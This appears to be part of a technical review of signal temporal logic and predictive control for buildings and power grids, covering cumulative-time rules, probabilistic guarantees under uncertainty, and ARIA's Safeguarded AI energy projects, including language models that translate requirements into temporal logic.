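Chen and colleagues claim that no temporal logic they know of, including STL, can express requirements on total time. But in their review of related work, they describe an exception, Signal Convolution Logic, which can express such requirements with a suitable weighting function.

The claim isn't right for STL either, at least for the discrete time steps on which the new logic operates. Take 57 of 60 readings again. At most three readings may be out of range, and there are

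$$\binom{60}{3} = \frac{60 \cdot 59 \cdot 58}{6} = 34{,}220$$

ways to choose these three. For each choice, an STL formula can require the other 57 readings to be in range. Joining all 34,220 alternatives with "or" gives a valid STL formula with exactly the right meaning. It contains almost two million comparisons.

A much shorter formula comes from splitting the hour in half. At most three bad readings in the hour means that, for some k from 0 to 3, the first half hour has at most k bad readings and the second has at most 3 − k. Splitting each half again in the same way, down to single readings, gives a formula with fewer than 3,000 comparisons, which is still far too long to check by eye.

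So the obstacle is length. It becomes overwhelming for the overvoltage rule, where choosing 16 readings out of 600,000 gives about $10^{79}$ combinations. (In continuous time there are infinitely many ways to spread out the permitted time, so no such list could ever be complete and the claim is more plausible.)

A mixed-integer program needs only one line for the total. Let $z_k$ be a binary variable that can be 1 only if reading $k$ is in range, with $M$ a large constant:

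$$T_k \ge 20 - M(1 - z_k), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{60} z_k \ge 57$$

The recovery rule for the cold room was already a sum of this kind, $z_k + z_{k+1} + z_{k+2} \ge 1$. A rule about total time differs only in the length of the sum and the number on the right. The standard encoding of STL already creates the variables $z_k$, so a toolbox such as BluSTL could support the new operator with little extra work. For a controller, cumulative-time STL would be a more convenient notation for a constraint that engineers can already write.

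The inverter's own protection probably has to enforce the overvoltage rule's shortest time limits, so the optimizer can leave them out. The aircraft converter of Hirose and colleagues, for example, received new commands every 2.5 ms, which is longer than the 1.6 ms the rule allows above 1.7.

### Controllers that keep a running total

A yearly limit causes a different problem. A building controller plans only hours or perhaps a day ahead, so it can't add up a whole year's time out of range in one plan. It can instead keep a running total of the time out of range so far and become more cautious as that total approaches the limit.

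Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2024), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, do this without temporal logic. They aim for at most 5% of readings out of range, a figure they take from EN 15251, the predecessor of EN 16798-1. After each 15-minute step, the controller updates a balance $b$:

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + 0.5\,(0.05 - v_t)$$

where $v_t$ is 1 if the temperature was out of range and 0 if it wasn't. A good reading adds 0.025 and a bad one subtracts 0.475, so 19 good readings pay for one bad one. The controller plans with a safety margin inside the comfort range, and a higher balance makes this margin smaller. When the balance falls to zero or below, the building's ordinary controller takes over.

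This requires no binary variables because each $v_t$ is a past measurement, not a decision variable. In the simulations, the optimization took about 6 to 12 milliseconds per step.

Shi and colleagues also prove that the average stays within the limit in the long run. Adding up all the updates gives

$$\text{share of bad readings} = 0.05 + \frac{b_0 - b_t}{0.5\,t}$$

If the balance never falls below some fixed value, the last term can exceed zero only by an amount that shrinks as $t$ grows. The proof assumes that the ordinary controller, once it has run long enough, keeps bad readings to 5% or less. This is plausible for a heating system with enough capacity, but not for one with a broken boiler.

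The guarantee covers the average since the controller started, not every period within that time. The balance of unused allowance has no upper limit, so a mild autumn can permit extra cold hours in January. That suits a yearly allowance but would not satisfy a rule about "any one minute".

Shi and colleagues simulated three buildings during their two coldest weeks, or more precisely the two weeks around the peak heating load. The table shows energy use as a percentage of what the default controller used:

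| Permitted share of bad readings | Home | School | Office floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25% | 71.0 | 91.1 | 77.0 |
| 5% | 69.9 | 88.8 | 72.9 |
| 20% | 68.2 | 86.1 | 70.4 |

The actual share of time out of range was slightly below the permitted share. Most of the saving was already present when the permitted share was 1.25%, and raising it to 5% saved another 1 to 4 percentage points. Most of the saving therefore came from predictive control and a cautious baseline rather than from permission to be out of range. The default controllers in the school and the office aimed for 22 °C when occupied, although the limit was 21 °C.

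The controller also ran in an occupied lecture hall in Switzerland, where its 5% setting used 20.5% less energy than the default controller. By contrast, no STL controller for buildings appears to have reached real operation.

Counting time has a drawback of its own, because a room at 20.9 °C counts the same as one at 15 °C. With the 5% setting, all three simulated buildings were out of range for 4 to 5% of the time, but the total shortfall ranged from 0.03 to 0.88 kelvin-hours. (One kelvin-hour is one degree too cold for one hour, or half a degree for two hours.)

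Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user set a discomfort budget in kelvin-hours. For example, a budget of 0.005 kelvin-hours per 15-minute step adds up to 0.48 a day, equivalent to being about half a degree too cold for one hour. The controller relaxes the temperature limits when discomfort is under budget and tightens them when it is over. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, the average shortfall stayed close to or below the budget. A penalty on slack variables can't guarantee this, because the same penalty leads to different amounts of discomfort in different weather and buildings.

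Within a single plan, a kelvin-hour budget is even easier to write than a limit on time. The slack variables $s_k$ of a soft comfort limit already measure the shortfall at each step. If $\Delta t$ is the length of a step in hours, then

$$\Delta t \sum_k s_k \le B$$

keeps the total within the budget $B$. This inequality is linear and needs no binary variables. STL can't express this budget exactly, even with a very long formula, because each predicate looks at one moment and the budget trades a deep shortfall now against a shallow one later. The usual way around this is to add the running total to the model as another signal. The requirement is then "always at most $B$", which is a plain limit again.

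### The simplest tool for each kind of rule

| Kind of rule | Examples | Simplest way to state it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain limit | 20–25 °C while occupied; at most 0.5% direct current; limited drift | Ordinary inequalities at each step |
| Deadline for recovery | 80% of the earlier current within 0.4 s | A fixed limit from the deadline onward if the start is known; STL if the controller's own decisions can start the clock |
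| Total | 1.6 ms per minute; 6% of occupied hours; kelvin-hours | A sum within the plan, or a running total over longer periods |

An owner who wants to avoid both long cold spells and frequent short ones needs a deadline as well as a total. In half-hour steps, with $B$ now the number of cold readings that the running account allows for the coming day, the two requirements are

$$z_k + z_{k+1} + z_{k+2} \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{48} (1 - z_k) \le B$$

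Both use the same 48 binary variables, so a controller that already enforces the deadline can add the total without any new ones.

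## What is guaranteed when weather, demand and models are uncertain

A controller's plan can respect every deadline and total, but the building can still violate them if the night is colder than forecast. Researchers have proved several guarantees that address this problem, both for STL and for related logics. They differ mainly in their assumptions about the uncertainty.

### What Theorem 2 proves

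Theorem 2 of Raman and colleagues gives a guarantee for controllers that keep past readings. Suppose the rule is "always $\varphi$", where $\varphi$ depends on the next $H$ steps. If the solver finds a plan at every step, the inputs the controller actually applied satisfy the rule in the model.

Whether $\varphi$ holds at step $t$ depends on the inputs from $t$ to $t+H-1$. By step $t+H$ the controller has applied all of them, so they are fixed values in the optimization problem. If the solver still finds a solution, those values must satisfy $\varphi$ at $t$. The same proof works for every $t$.

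This takes three conditions:

- The controller must know the disturbances of the next $2H$ steps exactly. For a one-hour recovery rule with half-hour steps, that means a perfect two-hour forecast.
- The building or grid must follow the model's equations.
- The solver must find a solution at every step.

The third condition is easy to overlook because nobody can check it before the controller runs. It can fail even if the forecasts and the model are perfect. Suppose the outdoor temperature around the four-step room drops from 0 to −15 °C just beyond the end of the forecast. If the room is at 20 °C when the cold arrives, it cools to 19.5 °C in half an hour even with its 3 kW heater at full power. The controller should have preheated the room, but the forecast did not extend far enough ahead to show the drop in time.

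The standard remedy in conventional MPC is to require every plan to end in a state from which the controller can stay within the limits indefinitely. The old plan extended by one step is then always a valid new plan. Raman and colleagues mention this theory but rely on a long enough horizon instead.

### When a step is infeasible

Forecast errors make infeasibility much more likely, because the cheapest plan usually goes up to the limit. Suppose the room is at 18.89 °C and has one step left to return to 20 °C. Full power is just enough if the outdoor temperature is 0 °C, as forecast. If it is −1 °C instead, the room reaches only 19.9 °C and misses the deadline. The next optimization problem then has no solution, because it includes the missed deadline, which can no longer be changed.

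The published algorithm does not specify what to do in this case. The controller could use Raman and colleagues' relaxation and require a robustness above $-\varepsilon$ instead of above 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rule "back to 20 °C within an hour" becomes "back to 19.9 °C within an hour". If an engineer fixes $\varepsilon$ in advance, Theorem 2 still applies, but to the looser rule. If the controller instead makes $\varepsilon$ as large as necessary each time, no guarantee can be stated in advance.

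This kind of relaxation also loosens temperatures but not deadlines, so a room at 17 °C when the hour is up needs $\varepsilon = 3$ even if it reaches 21 °C half an hour later. A single $\varepsilon$ also loosens every predicate by the same number, regardless of unit. In a formula about a microgrid, 0.05 could mean 0.05 Hz for the frequency, which is minor, and 5% of normal voltage, which is not. A handwritten controller avoids this mismatch between units by using a separate slack variable for each limit.

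### Between two readings

These guarantees cover the temperature or frequency only at the sampling instants. Raman and colleagues treat behavior between samples as outside the scope of their paper.

For an "always" rule, adding a large enough margin at the readings ensures that the rule also holds between them. If a quantity changes by at most $r$ per second and the readings are $\Delta t$ seconds apart, it can go at most $r\,\Delta t/2$ outside the range of two consecutive readings. In the microgrid with the diesel generator and two wind turbines, the frequency initially fell by 1.05 Hz per second and the steps were 0.02 seconds long. If that is the fastest it ever changes, the frequency can go at most about 0.01 Hz outside that range. The study's margin of 0.015 Hz would cover this but leave little room for errors in the model.

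Missed deadlines can also go undetected between readings. With half-hour readings, the sequence warm, cold, cold, warm satisfies the one-hour recovery rule. But the room may have dropped below 20 °C right after the first reading and recovered right before the last, leaving people in the cold for almost an hour and a half. Shorter time steps reduce this error but add binary variables.

### Comfort with 90% probability

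A controller can work without exact forecasts if its formula only has to hold with a given probability. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) describes a room controller that must satisfy its formula with at least 90% probability. The planning period ends at a fixed time, and at each step the controller measures the room's state and replans the remaining time.

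The temperatures follow a linear model with a random disturbance added at each step. Disturbances at different times must be independent. The engineer either knows only the range and approximate average of each disturbance, or knows that it is normally distributed with a given spread.

The method turns the probability requirement into linear constraints in two stages. First it splits the formula. If a formula joins $n$ limits with "and", each limit may fail with a probability of at most 10%/$n$, because the total then can't exceed 10%. Next, each limit gets a safety margin $m_k$:

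$$\bar T_k \ge 20 + m_k$$

where $\bar T_k$ is the average predicted temperature. For a normal disturbance, $m_k$ is a multiple of the standard deviation of the predicted temperature. If only the ranges are known, it is

$$m_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ln(1/\delta_k)\,\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the permitted probability of failure at step $k$ and $r_i$ is the width of the range by which disturbance $i$ can shift $T_k$.

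The heated room shows how large these margins get. Suppose random effects shift its temperature by up to ±0.5 °C in each half hour, which is what happens if the outdoor forecast is off by up to 5 °C. People are there for 17 steps, so each step may fail with a probability of 10%/17, or about 0.6%. For a plan whose heater settings are all fixed in advance, the margins in °C are:

| What the engineer assumes | 1 step ahead | 4 steps ahead | 24 steps ahead |
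| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case, every time | 0.50 | 1.72 | 4.60 |
| Only the range is known | 1.60 | 2.77 | 3.67 |
| Normal distribution with the same spread | 0.73 | 1.26 | 1.66 |

In the middle row, a 90% guarantee requires a larger margin than a 100% guarantee for the first 11 steps, because the general-purpose formula for $m_k$ is so conservative. A well-designed controller would use whichever margin is smaller.

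The method works less well for "eventually". It splits the event into cases, one for each moment at which the room could first be warm, and by default gives each case an equal share of the required probability. If the room must be warm at step 1 or step 2 with 90% probability, the method requires at least a 45% chance that it is first warm at step 1 and at least a 45% chance that it is first warm at step 2. A controller that reliably warms the room by step 1 fails this test. Unequal shares are possible, and assigning the whole 90% to step 1 gives a sensible constraint, but this replaces "eventually" with a fixed deadline.

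The research team ran two experiments, one in 2017 and one for the 2019 journal version, each with 200 simulations of one room.

| | 2017 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 12 hours | 23 hours |
| Requirement while occupied | Above a reference temperature | 19.4–20.6 °C, starting at most two half-hour steps after people arrive |
| Requirement at all times | None | 18.9–22.2 °C |
| Disturbance | Normal | Uniform within a fixed range |
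| Runs with infeasible constraints | 0 | 13 |
| Fan energy compared with a robust STL controller | 80% less | 18% less |

When the occupancy schedule is known in advance, the 2017 formula is a lower limit at the occupied steps. The 2019 formula nests an "until" inside an "eventually" inside an "always", but it amounts to a fixed band from two steps after people arrive, because the room must stay in the band until they leave. The problem with "eventually" therefore need not arise.

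The energy savings are relative to another STL controller, which guards against the worst disturbance in a bounded set. They reflect the extra energy that controller uses to be nearly certain of meeting the requirements, and would probably be similar if the limits were written by hand instead of in STL. The savings are also less dramatic than they sound, because a fan's energy use grows with the cube of the airflow. If the controller reduces the airflow evenly, using 80% less energy takes about 41% less air, and using 18% less energy takes only about 6% less.

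Replanning made a far bigger difference. In the 2017 experiment, a controller that planned once and never corrected itself used 1,337 kWh. The robust controller used 12.2 kWh and the probabilistic one 2.5 kWh.

None of the 200 runs in 2017 broke the rule, so the true probability of compliance is at least 98%, with 95% confidence. The controller only had to reach 90%. The approximations therefore made it more cautious than necessary, and it could probably have used even less energy.

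This guarantee, like Theorem 2, holds only if the solver finds a solution, and 13 runs in 2019 were infeasible. If 6.5% of days are infeasible and the guaranteed probability of meeting the specification is 90% on the others, it is only about 84% for an arbitrary day. The actual results were better. When the constraints were infeasible, the controller dropped them and maximized the expected robustness, and the temperature still met the specification.

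### Storage and turbines in random wind

*Controller Synthesis of Wind Turbine Generator and Energy Storage System* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2019) treats a problem on a shorter timescale. A simulated grid with a 600 MW thermal plant, a wind farm of 200 turbines and a storage unit suddenly loses 150 MW of generation. The frequency must never deviate from its nominal value by more than 0.5 Hz, or by more than 0.4 Hz from two seconds onward. The turbines' rotor speed is also limited.

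The specification is written in metric temporal logic, but the method accepts only formulas that consist of "always" clauses with fixed start times. Such a formula is a list of ordinary limits, and the optimization problem is a linear program.

The wind enters the model as continuous random noise. Xu and colleagues first plan for the system without noise, then calculate how far the noise can push the real system away from that plan. The distance stays below a bound for the whole period $T$ with a probability greater than

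$$1 - \frac{\alpha T}{\gamma}$$

where $\alpha$ measures the strength of the noise and $\gamma$ is the square of the bound. For 95% over five seconds, they have to tighten the frequency limits by about 0.217 Hz, from 0.5 to 0.28 Hz and from 0.4 to 0.19 Hz. If the noise-free plan meets the tighter limits, the noisy system meets the original ones at least 95% of the time.

This tightening takes up more than half of the 0.4 Hz band. About a third of it, 0.07 Hz, allows for the wind. The rest allows for uncertainty about the state of the grid at the start, since calculating the plan takes time. Raising the required probability from 95% to 99.9% divides the permitted failures by 50, which multiplies the wind's share by $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. The wind's share alone would then be 0.51 Hz, more than the entire band.

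The guarantee also covers only the disturbance that the plan was made for. When Xu and colleagues added a second, unannounced loss of 380 MW for a tenth of a second, the precomputed inputs still kept 81 of 100 runs within the limits. A feedback version, which switches between several precomputed plans depending on the measured state, succeeded in all 100. It has its own proof, which covers unplanned disturbances that leave the system in a state near one of those plans.

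In a larger example with nine buses, each line also had a power limit. Xu and colleagues first solved the problem without the line limits, found one overloaded line, added only that line's limit and solved again. All 100 simulated runs then complied with every limit. An engineer who writes constraints by hand could use the same shortcut.

### Electric cars and a table of two million cells

A guarantee that doesn't depend on a solver at run time is stronger still. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Frequency Regulation Utilising Electric Vehicles* provides one for a model of the British grid. The outage of August 2019 prompted the study. A lightning strike led to the loss of about 2,000 MW, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz and more than a million customers lost power.

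The model has four state variables, one of which is the frequency. The controller decides what share of the available plugged-in cars should help by charging less or by feeding power back. It comes from a finite abstraction, which works like this:

1. Divide the range of each state variable into intervals 0.05 wide. Together they form about two million four-dimensional cells.
2. For each cell and each possible share of cars (in steps of 5%), calculate every cell that the grid could be in one time step later, for any power loss up to the assumed maximum.
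3. Work backward from the target. A cell is good if some share of cars is certain to lead from it to the target or to another good cell.
4. Store that share for each good cell.

The result is a lookup table. Step 2 includes every behavior of the modeled grid, and sometimes extra ones, so a controller that works for the cells also works for the original equations. The engineer can see in advance which cells are good, so infeasibility can't arise unexpectedly during operation. Each table took about half a minute to compute, but adding a fifth state variable with 40 intervals would produce over 80 million cells, so the method suits small models.

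The study uses linear temporal logic, in which "eventually" normally has no time limit. British rules require the frequency to return to between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz within 60 seconds after a loss this large. The researchers express this rule with a special 60-second operator, but they omit the deadline from the formula they use to compute the controller. That formula requires the frequency to stay at or above 49.2 Hz and to reach two target bands at some point. With cars that can feed power back, the narrower band is 49.85–50 Hz.

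In the simulation, the new controller reached that band, while an ordinary controller settled at 49.72 Hz. The ordinary controller responds in proportion to the frequency error, so it responds only while some error remains and could not have reached the target. It did satisfy the actual 60-second rule. The new controller also used more of the cars' capacity. A fairer test would have given a conventional controller the same target.

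In simulation, the researchers also let up to 10% of the requested response vary at random, and the frequency still reached its targets, in one case after about 48 seconds. The proof covers uncertainty about the power loss but not about the cars. It also assumes that the grid's inertia stays the same after a large plant disconnects, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

### How much disturbance a building can tolerate

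*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) defines resilience as the largest $\varepsilon$ such that the system satisfies its STL formula under every disturbance that stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. This definition asks how large the disturbance may be instead of assuming its size. Robustness, by contrast, measures the margin of a single run.

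The heated room shows how the two relate. Suppose its heater settings are fixed and its temperature stays at least 0.4 °C above the limit when the outdoor temperature is as expected. If it is $e$ colder outside than expected, the room will be $e\,(1 - 0.9^n)$ colder than expected after $n$ half-hour steps. It therefore stays above the limit for two hours if the error is at most 1.16 °C, for twelve hours if it is at most 0.43 °C, and indefinitely if it is at most 0.40 °C.

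Das and colleagues calculate a bound of this kind for systems with many interacting variables. They find the largest tolerable disturbance by scenario optimization, which tests only a sample of cases, so it helps that they also prove robustness can't change faster than a known rate as the disturbance grows. Their method works in continuous time, leaving no gaps between readings. It analyzes a system whose behavior is already fixed and does not design a controller.

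In one example, a building with five rooms, the guarantee tolerates outdoor temperature fluctuations of about ±0.40 °C. The outdoor temperature often changes by ten degrees between night and afternoon, and a forecast for the next day can easily be wrong by a degree or two. So the guarantee would not last through an ordinary day unless something else corrected for the weather.

The rooms would not necessarily get too cold on such a day, because the calculation gives a lower bound that allows for a disturbance pushing in the most harmful direction the whole time. A controller that measures the rooms and replans would also correct most of the error. The figure is probably more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting when people will complain.

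A monitor can help once the weather has exceeded the tolerance. The heating monitor from 2025 detects when the third condition of Theorem 2 fails. If the monitor's own model is accurate enough, that leaves some time to switch on a backup heater or warn the occupants.

### The same uncertainty without temporal logic

Conventional MPC has three well-established ways of handling uncertainty:

- Robust MPC requires the limits to hold for every disturbance in a bounded set. This is the first row of the table of margins. Many versions also plan how the controller will correct for disturbances, which keeps the margins from growing with every step.
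- Chance-constrained MPC requires the limits to hold with a set probability. The other two rows are examples.
- Scenario MPC draws a sample of possible disturbances, such as past forecast errors, and requires the limits to hold in all of them.

Scenario MPC doesn't need a formula for the distribution. If the problem is convex and the samples are independent, the average probability of breaking a limit is at most the number of decision variables divided by one more than the number of scenarios. A plan with 24 heater settings therefore needs 239 scenarios to guarantee an average of at most 10%. Pippia and colleagues' building controller and the controller for the 16.7 Hz railway network both use scenarios, without temporal logic.

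An engineer can combine any of the three with handwritten limits. In the STL studies, too, the formula and the uncertainty model do separate jobs:

| Study | What comes from the formula | What comes from the uncertainty model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raman and colleagues | Which past readings the controller must keep | Nothing, since forecasts are exact |
| *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control* | Temperature limits for occupied hours | The margin on each limit |
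| Xu and colleagues | Frequency limits from 0 and 2 seconds | The tightening by 0.217 Hz |
| *Formal Controller Synthesis* | A minimum frequency and two target bands | The cells that the grid might reach |
| Das and colleagues | The margin of the undisturbed run | How quickly a disturbance uses it up |

The right-hand column contains nearly all the work of dealing with uncertainty, and it would be the same for a handwritten list of limits.

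The two jobs do interact when the best time to meet a requirement depends on how the weather turns out. Suppose a microgrid's battery must be full at some time during the day, and the sun is equally likely to shine only in the morning or only in the afternoon. The battery can be full at noon on half of the days and at 5 pm on the other half. A plan that fixes the time in advance would fail on half of the days, even though the battery can be full at some time every day.

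A scenario controller can express this with one binary variable per scenario and time step, so that the requirement can be met at a different time in each scenario. With 100 scenarios and 24 hourly steps, that is 2,400 binary variables. The problem is then no longer convex, so the simple rule for the number of scenarios no longer applies. An STL formula states the requirement in one line, and software can generate the constraints for every scenario, but the solver still has to handle all 2,400 variables.

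## What guaranteed-safe AI projects in energy have worked on

A solver both finds a plan and makes sure it meets the constraints. Guaranteed-safe AI splits these jobs between an AI system, which proposes a plan or a controller, and a separate program, which checks it. ARIA, the UK research agency, set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach, and funded two projects that tried to apply it to energy.

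### What ARIA asked of energy teams

In August 2024 ARIA's call for proposals offered £5.4 million to about ten teams across all application areas, for work until March 2026. A second phase was to give about £8 million to two to four teams. ARIA hoped that by 2028 an operator would be using a safeguarded AI system in practice.

It suggested five kinds of energy problem:

- dispatching power in real time to balance supply and demand
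- monitoring and stabilizing the grid's phase
- forecasting demand, with probabilities
- keeping network models up to date, for example when homes add solar panels
- planning new transmission lines

Only the first two are control problems. The others are about models, forecasts and investment.

In the first phase, teams would write their models and specifications by hand or find existing ones, starting with simple test problems and working up to realistic ones. AI tools for writing the models and specifications would follow in the second phase.

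ARIA wanted applications worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. In his original thesis for the programme, Dalrymple also set a threshold of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. If balancing Britain's grid costs £3 billion a year, the lower of the two published figures, a 10% saving would meet that threshold at £300 million a year. But conventional optimization might save as much. ARIA's stated aim was to show that guaranteed-safe AI can add economic value beyond mainstream AI, so it mainly had in mind a comparison with AI that lacks guarantees, not with conventional optimization.

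### Specifications and temporal logic

Formal specifications were central to the plan. Dalrymple wanted proofs about properties that typically look like this:

$$P\big(B \text{ holds at } t_1 \mid A \text{ holds at } t_0\big) \in [l, u]$$

For the railway station's battery, this could mean "if the charge is below 30% now, it will be at least 50% half an hour from now, with a probability of at least 99%". The STL version allowed the battery to reach 50% at any moment within the half hour. Dalrymple's form refers to a single moment, so expressing "within" requires an extra variable that records whether the battery has reached 50% yet.

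The revised thesis of May 2026 mentions temporal logic, though the original thesis and the call do not. In the revised version, Ammann describes specifications as "probabilistic temporal-logic claims" and as comparisons with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. ARIA's list of funded theory projects also includes a University of Birmingham project on "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic". None of these documents mentions STL specifically.

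A supermartingale certificate is a good example of a proof that is hard to find but easier to check. In its simplest form, it is a function $V$ of the system's state with three properties:

- It is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- On average, it never increases from one step to the next.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of $V$ at the start. If that value is 0.01, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 99%. An AI system can search for $V$ by any method, even guessing, because the checker only has to confirm the three properties.

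### SAGEflex: a thousand devices on one feeder

The first energy project, SAGEflex, ran from February 2025 to May 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project page, Britain will soon have millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, too many for a central computer to dispatch. The page also states that learning agents could coordinate these devices, but that grid operators won't adopt the agents without safety guarantees.

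*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026), the main paper, addresses the first problem. It simulates 1,000 homes on a standard test network with 123 connection points. Each home has a battery, a heat pump or a small generator, and its own small neural network sets that device's power every 15 minutes. The neural network's only inputs are eight local numbers, including the time, the electricity prices, the outdoor temperature and the voltage at the home. The homes don't communicate with each other during operation.

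They do train together. The training program simulates many days, calculates every voltage with an exact model of the feeder, and works out how a change in each home's power would affect any voltage outside the limits. It then adjusts all 1,000 neural networks to reduce

$$\text{cost} + \sum_r \lambda_r V_r$$

where each $V_r$ measures one type of violation, such as voltage outside 0.95–1.05 of normal or too little charge in the batteries at the end of the day. After each round of training, the weight $\lambda_r$ grows in proportion to the remaining violation:

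$$\lambda_r \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda_r + \alpha V_r)$$

This is a soft constraint whose penalty keeps rising while the agents violate it. The engineer doesn't have to guess the right penalty weight, as they would for the penalty-based data center controller, but the agents can still violate the constraint to some extent when training ends.

Calculating the effect of every home on every voltage is slow, so the program uses each result for 80 small updates before calculating a new one. A second penalty keeps the homes' decisions close to those the result was valid for. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, three to five times faster than a version that recalculated after every update.

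On one test day, the voltage penalty had this effect:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest voltage (limit 1.05) | 1.0862 | 1.0595 |
| Robustness of "always between 0.95 and 1.05" | −0.0362 | −0.0095 |
| Cost for the day | $4,452 | $4,724 |

The penalty removed about three quarters of the excess voltage and raised the cost by 6%, but the feeder's voltage still exceeded its limit. Training with a tighter limit might have helped, as it did for the turbines that supported a diesel generator.

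Only the limits on the devices themselves held at every step. Simple logic in the simulated equipment enforced them, regardless of the neural network's output. A battery stopped charging when it was full, and a local controller kept each heated home within its comfort band.

Over 31 days in January, the agents' costs were about 12% lower than those of an easy baseline, in which the batteries did nothing, the heat pumps held a constant temperature and the generators always ran at full power. All the other baselines were learning methods. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the agents with MPC or a central optimizer, even though one of their cases had only 10 devices and a conventional solver could probably have handled it. The result therefore doesn't show whether learning agents do better than conventional optimization.

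The study uses neither STL nor a machine-checked proof. Its requirements are simple limits at every time step and targets for the end of the day, so temporal logic would have added little. The study tests the agents only in simulation, using real data on household demand, weather and prices.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists one other key output, on data centers that help stabilize the grid's frequency. It uses reinforcement learning to set power limits for each group of graphics processors in real time. A related conference paper in Oxford's repository, *Evaluating and comparing the potentials in primary response*, used a mixed-integer linear program and job records from two real data centers to estimate how much of this service they could provide. SAGEflex's third objective was to connect its software to ARIA's "gatekeeper", the part of the system that checks an AI's actions. The project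 page lists no output for this objective.

The second energy project, SAINTES at the University of Exeter, worked on decision support for energy systems. It does not yet seem to have published an experiment with a stated safety constraint, a baseline and a measured result, so it cannot be compared with the STL studies.

### Why ARIA changed direction

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single organization to develop the programme's AI systems, which would write models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier can check. It cancelled this part of the programme in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

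ARIA then dropped the applications area's planned second phase for energy and other physical systems, although existing projects could finish. It again cited the pace of AI progress, this time saying that powerful AI with dangerous uses was already openly available and that protecting software had become more urgent.

Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in the revised thesis. The £18 million went to tools for modeling and proof. Ammann also thought an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned to spend on both phases of the original applications area.

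None of these reasons concerns results from the energy projects, so the change is not evidence that formal guarantees fail in energy. But it did remove the phase in which energy teams would have written specifications with AI and checked the results with a verifier.

Proofs are easier in one respect for the new projects. According to ARIA's 2024 call, verified software needs no separate world model because the specification already contains what matters. A proof about a program can start from its code, while a proof about a heated building also needs accurate values for the building's heat losses. ARIA left such software out at the time because people already considered it possible and valuable. ARIA's cybersecurity call requires machine-checked proofs, and a separate team attacks the finished software to look for weaknesses.

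The programme still has some connection to energy. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for internet connections in infrastructure such as power grids. Ammann lists energy dispatch and grid modeling as possible later applications and says another call is possible in 2027, the year the programme ends.

### Can AI write the specification?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can argue that ARIA stopped too soon. Writing temporal logic takes expertise, but language models can now do much of it.

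Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, studied how far one can trust an AI-written formula. A formula can follow the grammar perfectly and still have the wrong deadline or the wrong operator. Their program therefore scores each translation in two ways before accepting it:

1. A language model translates the formula back into English, and another compares this with the original sentence.
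2. The translator repeats its work several times, and the program checks how many of the formulas mean the same thing.

The program withholds a formula if its score is too suspicious. To set the threshold, engineers need $n$ example sentences with known correct formulas. If the program would accept $e$ wrong formulas among these examples, the rule for an error rate of at most $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{e + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

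With 99 examples and $\alpha$ = 5%, it may accept at most four wrong formulas. The guarantee holds on average for new sentences that resemble the examples.

It is weaker than it sounds, because the 5% is a share of all sentences, including those for which the program returns nothing. A program that accepts only a tenth of its formulas and gets half of those wrong would also pass.

For STL, neither score alone distinguished correct from incorrect formulas very well. Given one of each, the back-translation score ranked the incorrect formula as more suspicious about 63% of the time, and the repetition score did so about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are for GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, and a better translator would make fewer errors to catch.

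Back-translation could be useful in energy. The neighborhood formula with both limits inside the "eventually" would translate back to "at least once an hour, every quarter is below 300 and every quadrant is below 200", and an engineer would probably notice the mistake. But the method only compares a formula with the sentence it came from, so it wouldn't have revealed that the Texas rule doesn't define a site's consumption before a disturbance.

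Wang, Luo and colleagues intended their work for robots and other autonomous systems. No one seems to have published an experiment in which a language model writes STL for a building or a grid. In energy, researchers have used language models mostly to set up and run conventional models. *B2G-Agent* (2026) presents a system of language-model agents for tasks that involve both buildings and the grid. It cites similar systems that generate power grid models, run simulations and turn written instructions into microgrid schedules.

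AI also weakens the argument that STL saves engineers from writing constraints by hand, because a language model can write them instead. The better argument now is that a person has to check the result, and one line of STL is easier to read than a thousand inequalities. Ammann makes a similar point about verification in general, that once AI writes the proofs, people have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions.

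### Proposing a plan and checking it

Checking a finished plan is much easier than finding one. For the twelve-hour recovery rule, a solver has to choose values for 27 binary variables, while a checker only has to confirm from 27 predicted temperatures that each of 25 groups of three includes a warm reading. An AI system could therefore propose a plan for a problem that is too complicated for a solver, and a short program could accept or reject it.

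This works just as well with a conventional solver, whose plans are equally easy to check. Even "infeasible" can come with a proof. When the room in the first example was at 18.8 °C with a window open, the proof that it couldn't reach 20 °C in half an hour was a single line:

$$T \le 18.8 - 0.1\,(18.8 - 9) + 2 = 19.82 < 20$$

For larger linear problems, solvers can provide multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction like this one. Dalrymple included branch-and-bound certificates among those the programme's proof language might accept.

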